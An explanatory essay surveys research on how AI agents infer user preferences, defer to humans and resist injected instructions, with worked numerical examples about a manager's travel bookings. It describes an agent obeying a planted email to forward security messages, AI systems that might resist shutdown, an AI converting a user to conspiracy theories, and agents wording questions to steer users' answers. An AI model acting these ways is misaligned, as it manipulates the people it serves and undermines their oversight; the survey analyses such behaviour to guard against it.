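Asking for past decisions takes the user's time, so an agent might use a description of her instead. Flemings and Annavaram tested nine language models on 1,000 people from five published studies of privacy, including 200 from Wu's. They gave the models each person's experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, age and similar details, but none of the person's decisions about sharing data. The models then predicted each person's answers to the questions in that person's study.

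The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. On Wu's questions, where it had to choose among all four answers, it scored 42.7%. Giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 54.0%. The comparison favors this simple method because it used other participants' answers and the person's own, while the model had seen none. But the gap suggests that the models could not predict what people in general would say, let alone what a particular person would say.

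Telling eight of the models about a person's experience and attitudes improved their average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points. Stated attitudes alone were often less useful than experience with AI alone. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox", the finding that people who say they worry about privacy often share their data anyway. Newer models may do better, but using larger models or longer reasoning made almost no difference in this study.

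The medical models that predicted patients' CPR choices from similar descriptions were more accurate than the patients' partners, but they had learned from many other patients' answers to the same question. For decisions about sharing data, as in Wijesekera's phone study, a handful of a person's own decisions seems to be more useful than a description of that person.

### Treating an instruction as evidence

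Past decisions are of little use when a situation is unlike any the user has decided before. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent handle such situations by inferring why its designer gave it the instruction it has. The paper studies reward functions for robots, but the idea applies to other instructions. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so the robot should treat the function as evidence of what she wanted in those situations, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere.

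Their main assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function if it leads to behaviour she would really like in the environment she has in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of scores she writes down, w\* is the set that reflects what she truly wants, and M̃ is the environment she has in mind. A robot that follows w̃ in that environment takes some route ξ, and φ(ξ) counts what it encounters, such as the number of grass squares. The expression in square brackets is the true value of that route to her, and E is its average if the robot could take several routes. The number β says how reliably she chooses a good instruction. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

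P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

The robot starts with a prior belief P(w\*) about what the user might want, then gives more weight to aims that would have led the user to write what they did.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on a map with two routes to its target, one across six squares of dirt and the other across four squares of grass. She can tell it to take the shortest route or to avoid grass. She chooses "avoid grass", which means the robot loses one point per dirt square and three per grass square, so it takes the dirt route.

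If she does mind grass that much, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the chance that she would write "avoid grass" is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8%. If she minds grass no more than dirt, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −4, and the chance is 12%.

The robot then goes to work on a new map, where it finds red ground that she never mentioned. It can take a shortcut over three dirt squares and one red square, or a detour over eight dirt squares. Say it considered three possible aims equally likely at the start:

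| What she might want | Probability after her instruction | Value of shortcut | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass; red ground is a disaster (−100) | 47% | −103 | −8 |
| Avoid grass; red ground is a treasure (+100) | 47% | +97 | −8 |
| Grass is fine; red ground doesn't matter (0) | 6% | −3 | −8 |

Her instruction gave the robot a lot of information about grass but none about red ground, because she would have written the same instruction under either of the first two aims. A robot that took the instruction literally would treat the red square as carrying no penalty and drive across it. A robot that averaged over the three aims would also drive across, since the shortcut is worth −3 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

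In their simulations the red ground was lava, and robots that reasoned this way largely avoided it, even when they had no sensor category for lava. The robots had much more trouble avoiding it when software had already classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could misclassify lava as the target. The maps were simple, and the researchers chose the instructions themselves instead of collecting them from real designers. They also acknowledge that the same caution would make a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

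The manager's assistant could reason similarly about the €390 ticket that involves a night on a bench. When the manager set her limit, she had in mind trips on which a cheaper ticket was simply better. The limit is therefore good evidence that she cares about price, but almost no evidence of how she feels about spending a night on a bench.

This is a good answer to the problem of unforeseen situations, but it assumes that w\* exists. If the manager has no view on refunds, there is no true score for the assistant to recover. The formula also treats the designer's mistakes as random, whereas an anchor or a default pushes many people in the same direction. An agent using the formula would therefore mistake that influence for part of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they want to model such systematic errors in future work.

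### Asking about what the instruction left out

Later work mostly adds ways to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then infer one aim that would explain them all. Similarly, a manager might find it easier to say what she wants for a trip to Lisbon and for a trip to New York than to write one rule for every trip.

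In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the user questions. In the paper's example, Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her flight-booking program until it picks the right ticket, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. The program can't infer from her instruction how much she minds them, so it offers her two scoring rules, one that would choose a $6 overnight flight and one that would choose an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the program learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

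In simulations, small questions like this one gave better results on new flights than the original method after as few as five answers. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends this work and also has the agent avoid actions whose value is uncertain. But Mindermann's simulated users had fixed preferences and made only random errors. A real Alice who had never thought about overnight flights might answer differently if the program asked whether she would pay $2 more to sleep in her own bed.

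### Rules written after the request

Another approach still uses fixed rules, but they are written only after the user makes a request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, have a language model write a short policy for each request, which an ordinary program then enforces. In their example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send email only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. The model that writes the policy receives her request and other trusted information, such as the list of addresses, but not the emails, so nobody can change the policy by sending her a message.

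This approach falls between rule-based authorization and learned intent. The model has to guess what Alice would permit, but it does so only once, before the agent starts work, and produces a rule that she or someone else can read. Claude Code's auto mode instead evaluates each action as it comes up.

In a small test with 20 tasks, an agent completed an average of 12.0 with these task-specific policies, 14.0 with no restrictions, and none under a fixed rule against changing anything. Under a fixed rule that banned only deletion, the agent completed 12.2 but still obeyed a planted email that told it to forward messages about security flaws. The task-specific policies blocked the forwarding, except when the user had asked the agent to do whatever her urgent emails requested.

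Some requests can't be turned into a precise policy at the start. If a user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", nobody knows yet who that is. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the policy refer to what the agent finds. The agent must first look up the transactions, and may then send money only to a person and in an amount listed there. If the user asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list, the policy at first allows it only to open the list, and the model writes the rest once the contents are known. The researchers call this "deferred" policy generation, though the model rather than a human makes the later decision.

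The policies were tested against an attacker assumed to have complete control of the agent. On a set of short tasks, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, while the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than it did without them. On longer tasks, the policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks. Some failures came from reading the request too literally. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the booking system listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

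These figures, like the results of Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, provide little information about choices on which users differ. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that their guarantees depend on trusting that model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that no one can fully check the model's work, because the request it has to match is in ordinary language and may be ambiguous.

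Two systems from November 2026 limit how much depends on the model's guess. *Trident* (2026) adds a fixed policy to the one the model writes. For example, a company might forbid an agent to pay a supplier more than $5,000, while the model sets a lower limit for today's task. The agent needs approval to exceed the lower limit, and not even the user can approve a payment above the company's. *CapLite* (2026) has no model-written policy. The agent can use a recipient's address if the user put it in her request, but if she only described the person, the program asks her to confirm whom she meant.

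The manager's January rules failed largely because of things she didn't know yet, and much of that information is available if the rule is written after the request. By March, a model writing the policy for her Lisbon trip can use the dates, the fares and the time she has to speak. But "book me a flight" doesn't indicate whether she would pay €55 for the right to cancel. Tiffany and colleagues say that a vague request will produce a broad policy, and that the need for confirmation depends on the user's tolerance for risk and whether the action can be undone, which can't be determined from the request alone.

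A user's earlier answers might show when she wants to decide for herself. Wu's participants said thousands of times that they wanted the assistant to ask again, and a predictor trained on those answers too might learn to recognize such cases.

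## When an agent should defer to a human whose preference is not settled

An agent that recognizes such a case can hand the decision back to the user. This helps if her answer is likely to be better than the agent's guess. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot has an action in mind. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. The game was meant for AI systems that might resist being shut down, but Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that it applies whenever an agent can leave a decision to a human.

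The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know U, the action's value to her. U is negative if the action would harm her, and stopping is worth 0. The human knows U, although she could not have written a general rule that the robot could have used to work it out.

### Why deferring can't hurt if she knows the answer

A human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The robot's three choices are therefore worth

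Acting: E[U]

Stopping: 0

Deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as big as either of them, so its average can't be lower than E[U] or 0. If asking is free, the robot loses nothing by deferring, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. It expects to gain whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

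Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3:

Acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Stopping: 0

Deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

### Mistakes and interruptions

People also give wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. If the human errs with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then gives

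0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring beats acting as long as 7 − 13e is more than 1, so e must be below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot should ask even someone who is wrong 40% of the time, because its own plan is barely better than doing nothing. A more confident robot should defer only to a more reliable human. If the chance of the bad outcome were only 5%, acting would be worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring would be better only if the human were wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

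It also matters which mistakes she makes. Someone who approves every request by reflex lets good and bad actions through alike, so deferring to her gives 7 − 6 = 1, the same as the robot would get by acting alone. Many mistakes, however, do little harm. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who chooses almost at random between options she can hardly tell apart, but rarely gets it wrong when one is much better.

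Asking also takes time. If each question reduces the payoff by c, deferring is worth 7 − 13e − c. With e = 0.2, the robot should ask only if c is less than 3.4. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking from the cost of stepping in, which the human pays only when she decides to check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she would correct the agent, a correction would save €50, and checking would take €10 of her time. The question is worth 0.1 × (€50 − €10) = €4, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs less than €4. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original game to a series of decisions, in which an AI learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low.

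### A human with nothing to report

All these calculations assume that U exists. Wängberg and colleagues write that the human knows her utility "by definition", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a key assumption that she acts at least roughly according to a utility function. The manager who has never thought about refunds has no value of U for her assistant to learn.

If the human's answer depends only on the wording of the question, and the wording has nothing to do with what is good for her, the game models her answer as a coin flip. Her chance of answering wrongly, e, is then 0.5, and deferring is worth 0.5, which is worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human whose choice is unrelated to U to lightning that happens to strike the robot, since neither gives the robot a reason to wait. But even the coin-flip model assumes too much, because without a U none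 of her answers could be wrong, and e has no meaning.

An agent built on the game would still try to estimate e, and this could cause serious mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a human who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may reverse her choice the next time. A robot has less reason to defer to people who seem irrational. The agent could therefore stop consulting the manager about refunds because she hasn't made up her mind about them.

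Developers who train language models on human judgments usually make people pick one of two responses, which hides whether they had a firm preference or were unsure. One remedy is to let preferences be incomplete, so that "I can't say which is better" counts as an answer.

### Influence through questions

The airline's offer of €250 to fly the next morning seemed a clear case for calling the manager. Suppose an AI agent can send her either of these messages:

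- "The airline will pay you €250 to fly tomorrow morning instead. Shall I accept?"
- "You still have a seat today and would be there for the opening session. Shall I keep it?"

Both messages are accurate, and she might well say yes to both. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) lists a tendency to agree among the biases that affect people's answers, along with a preference for the first or last option, and notes that such biases do not shrink with more data. An agent rewarded for saving money could learn to send the first message without lying.

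*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the first answer as final. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, and it has a reason to ask its mother because it finds it easier to succeed as a banker. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If the parents always agree, the child learns the same fact from either of them, and the process is uninfluenceable.

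In an intermediate case, the parents may disagree, but the child has no idea what either would say. The child can't steer the result towards banking, but its choice of parent may still determine its career. A well-meaning assistant is often in this position. He doesn't know how his wording will affect the manager, so he can't use it to steer her, but a different message might have led her to choose a different flight.

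The company could write one standard message in advance, so that the agent can't rig the answer through its choice of wording. The answer would still depend on how the message is worded. This is an improvement if whoever writes the message gains nothing from either answer, but not if the airline writes it.

### Values and the role of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should stop treating preferences as basic, because people build them from their values and reasons. In the paper's model, a person judges the options by each of her values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a richer country without political freedom may be unable to weigh the values involved. An agent that models these steps separately could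 know a lot about her values and still record that she has no overall preference.

This describes the manager well. Her assistant can be confident that she dislikes both waste and being trapped. But the wording affects how she weighs the two, so he can't tell from her values which ticket to buy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning as an area where people usually know how to make such trade-offs. They are probably right about most of a trip, though not about every feature of a ticket.

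They also discuss giving people what they would want if they were better informed. This works if the manager doesn't realize how often her meetings move, but not if she knows all the facts and could still go either way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main proposal, to hold an agent to the norms of its role, is more useful here. They suggest that a good assistant accepts that some choices are hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed choice. By that standard, an agent that picks the message most likely to get a yes has behaved badly, even if the manager is delighted with her €250. The standard still applies when she has no preferences about flights, because it doesn't depend on them. But it is vague about what a fair message would look like, and they leave the details of the norms for society to agree on.

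### Answering to every version of a person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward function that can change, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the AI counts each rating he gives at the time, the total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and positive from the third onward. An AI that maximizes this total over three or more rounds therefore converts him.

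Using only Bob's first ratings would protect him, but the same rule would keep someone who is already a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind. Using only Bob's last ratings would ignore the objections he had before the AI influenced him. Stopping the AI from planning ahead is not enough either, because some forms of influence, such as clickbait and leading questions, work immediately.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious one, which they propose themselves, the AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person that could come about would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only option that meets this condition is doing nothing.

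We can apply this rule to the manager by treating her reactions to two wordings as two versions of her. For the refund, doing nothing leaves her without a ticket. Both versions would rather have either ticket than stay at home, so the agent may book one, but the rule doesn't determine which one. For the oversold flight, doing nothing means keeping her seat. Only one version would rather have the €250, so the agent must turn the offer down.

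That result is reasonable, mainly because keeping the seat is reasonable. In a hospital, doing nothing could mean not starting a ventilator or not switching off one that is already running, so under this rule whoever defines inaction makes much of the decision.

### Putting limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern that influence. They treat even asking about a preference as an intervention, because the wording of a question can change the answer.

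In their model, what happens next depends on the AI's action and, separately, on how it presents information and asks for input:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, b is her beliefs, a is the AI's action and m is the presentation. The AI chooses a, while designers and institutions set m. This division is useful because a company can test and regulate the wording of a request without changing the agent's other behaviour. However, an agent that writes its own messages chooses both a and m.

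Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on what the AI may do to a person:

- It should not set her immediate wants, goals and deeper values against one another.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- It should keep her options open when her preferences are uncertain.

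These limits give little guidance on a single question about a ticket. Requiring accuracy rules out lies, but both messages about the oversold flight were true. Checking whether people change their choice once they learn how it was influenced is also a weak test, since hardly any patients revised their pre-ticked medical forms after learning about the ticks. The limit on changing the manager's preferences requires a baseline, and neither message is an obvious candidate. Keeping options open favours the refundable ticket, but she hadn't decided whether that was worth €55.

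The limits make more sense for an agent that sends her hundreds of messages a year. Its developer could compare her choices with those of similar users who received randomly worded messages, and check whether the choices diverged over time. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the measures or the tolerances, and they offer no experiment. They say that systems with little influence need less elaborate protection, which seems right for an agent that books four flights a year.

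### The authority of an answer formed on the spot

Perhaps it doesn't matter that the manager had no preference until her assistant asked. Parents who spend a week choosing a name for their baby may have had no preference at the start, but the choice is still theirs, and nobody thinks the registrar should therefore pick a different name. Likewise, if the manager looks at both tickets, thinks for a moment and says "the cheap one", her assistant should buy it.

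On this view, her answer is a decision, whereas in the off-switch game it is only evidence of her preference. A robot that treats her answer as evidence should overrule her whenever it trusts its own estimate more. If her answer is a decision, the agent must accept her "no" to a €405 ticket even if it is 95% sure that she would have said yes the day before.

Benavoli and colleagues' work on incomplete preferences includes a formal model of one instruction, the instruction to shut down. In this model, whether the human prefers the agent to shut down depends on whether she tells it to. Her instruction has lexical priority, so no amount of progress on the task can outweigh it.

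The argument is convincing for choices that are mainly the principal's own business, but it has limits. The answer has to be a considered one, which rules out the toddler's and probably the reflexive click. The agent also can't create its own authority. If it sends the message about €250 because it expects that message to get a yes, the agent has made the choice itself, and her yes doesn't authorize it. Any wording may affect her answer, but we can require that the agent not choose the wording for that effect.

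An answer formed on the spot authorizes the agent to act on this ticket, but it is poor evidence of what she would want for next month's, because she could easily have answered differently. If the agent turns her answer into a rule about refunds, it has made up a policy and attributed it to her.

Someone might object that an answer can't have much authority if an equally fair question would have produced the opposite one. This objection is stronger when the person can't take the answer back. The manager can call an hour later and change her mind, at least about a refundable ticket. A patient who fills in a living will may be in a coma when it takes effect, so her doctors have more reason to ask how she arrived at her answer.

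### How to ask

If an agent's questions can influence the answers, it should ask in a way that reduces mistakes, takes little of the human's attention, and gives the agent as little control over the result as possible.

The assistant should show the principal what each option would lead to. It could write: "€340 with no refund, or €395 with a full refund. You cancelled two of your last ten trips." If that rate continues, the cheaper ticket has a 20% chance of wasting €340, an average loss of €68, which is more than the €55 she would save. If she had cancelled only one trip in ten, the average loss would be €34 and the cheaper ticket would be the better choice on average. She may still weigh the risk differently, but the choice depends largely on how often she cancels.

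The agent should not preselect either option, and it should vary which comes first. It should also offer "no preference" so that she doesn't have to invent one. If she doesn't reply in time, the safest fallback is usually whatever she can most easily undo. The company should choose that fallback beforehand, so that the agent can't determine the outcome by asking when she is asleep.

Questions should also be few. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day, each like the one worth +10 or −20. A question costs 0.5, and the human gets 5% of answers wrong, plus 0.4 percentage points for every question that day. If the agent asks k questions and otherwise acts alone, its gain over never asking is

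k × (6 − 13 × (0.05 + 0.004k) − 0.5) = k × (4.85 − 0.052k)

The gain peaks at about 113, when the agent asks 47 questions. If it asks about all 100 actions, it loses 35, so it would do better never to ask. Real actions differ, so the agent should save its questions for those where it is least sure and a mistake would do the most harm.

Sometimes an agent does better to try an action than to ask first. If the human can undo a bad action, reducing the loss from 20 to 2, acting first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, provided she notices every bad result. Asking first, with a 10% error rate and a loss of 0.5 for asking, is worth 5.2. But if she overlooks half of the bad results, the trial is worth only 3.7. Trials are therefore better suited to changes she will see anyway, such as a new calendar layout, than to changes in files she rarely opens.

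Trials have a further advantage when the manager has no settled preference, because she can react to the option itself instead of a description. They can also bias her, since people tend to keep what they already have. An agent shouldn't treat her silence at the end of a trial as approval, and where it can, it should let her try both options. After a few months of refundable tickets and a few months of non-refundable ones, she will have cancelled some trips and kept others, and her assistant can then ask her for a rule about refunds.
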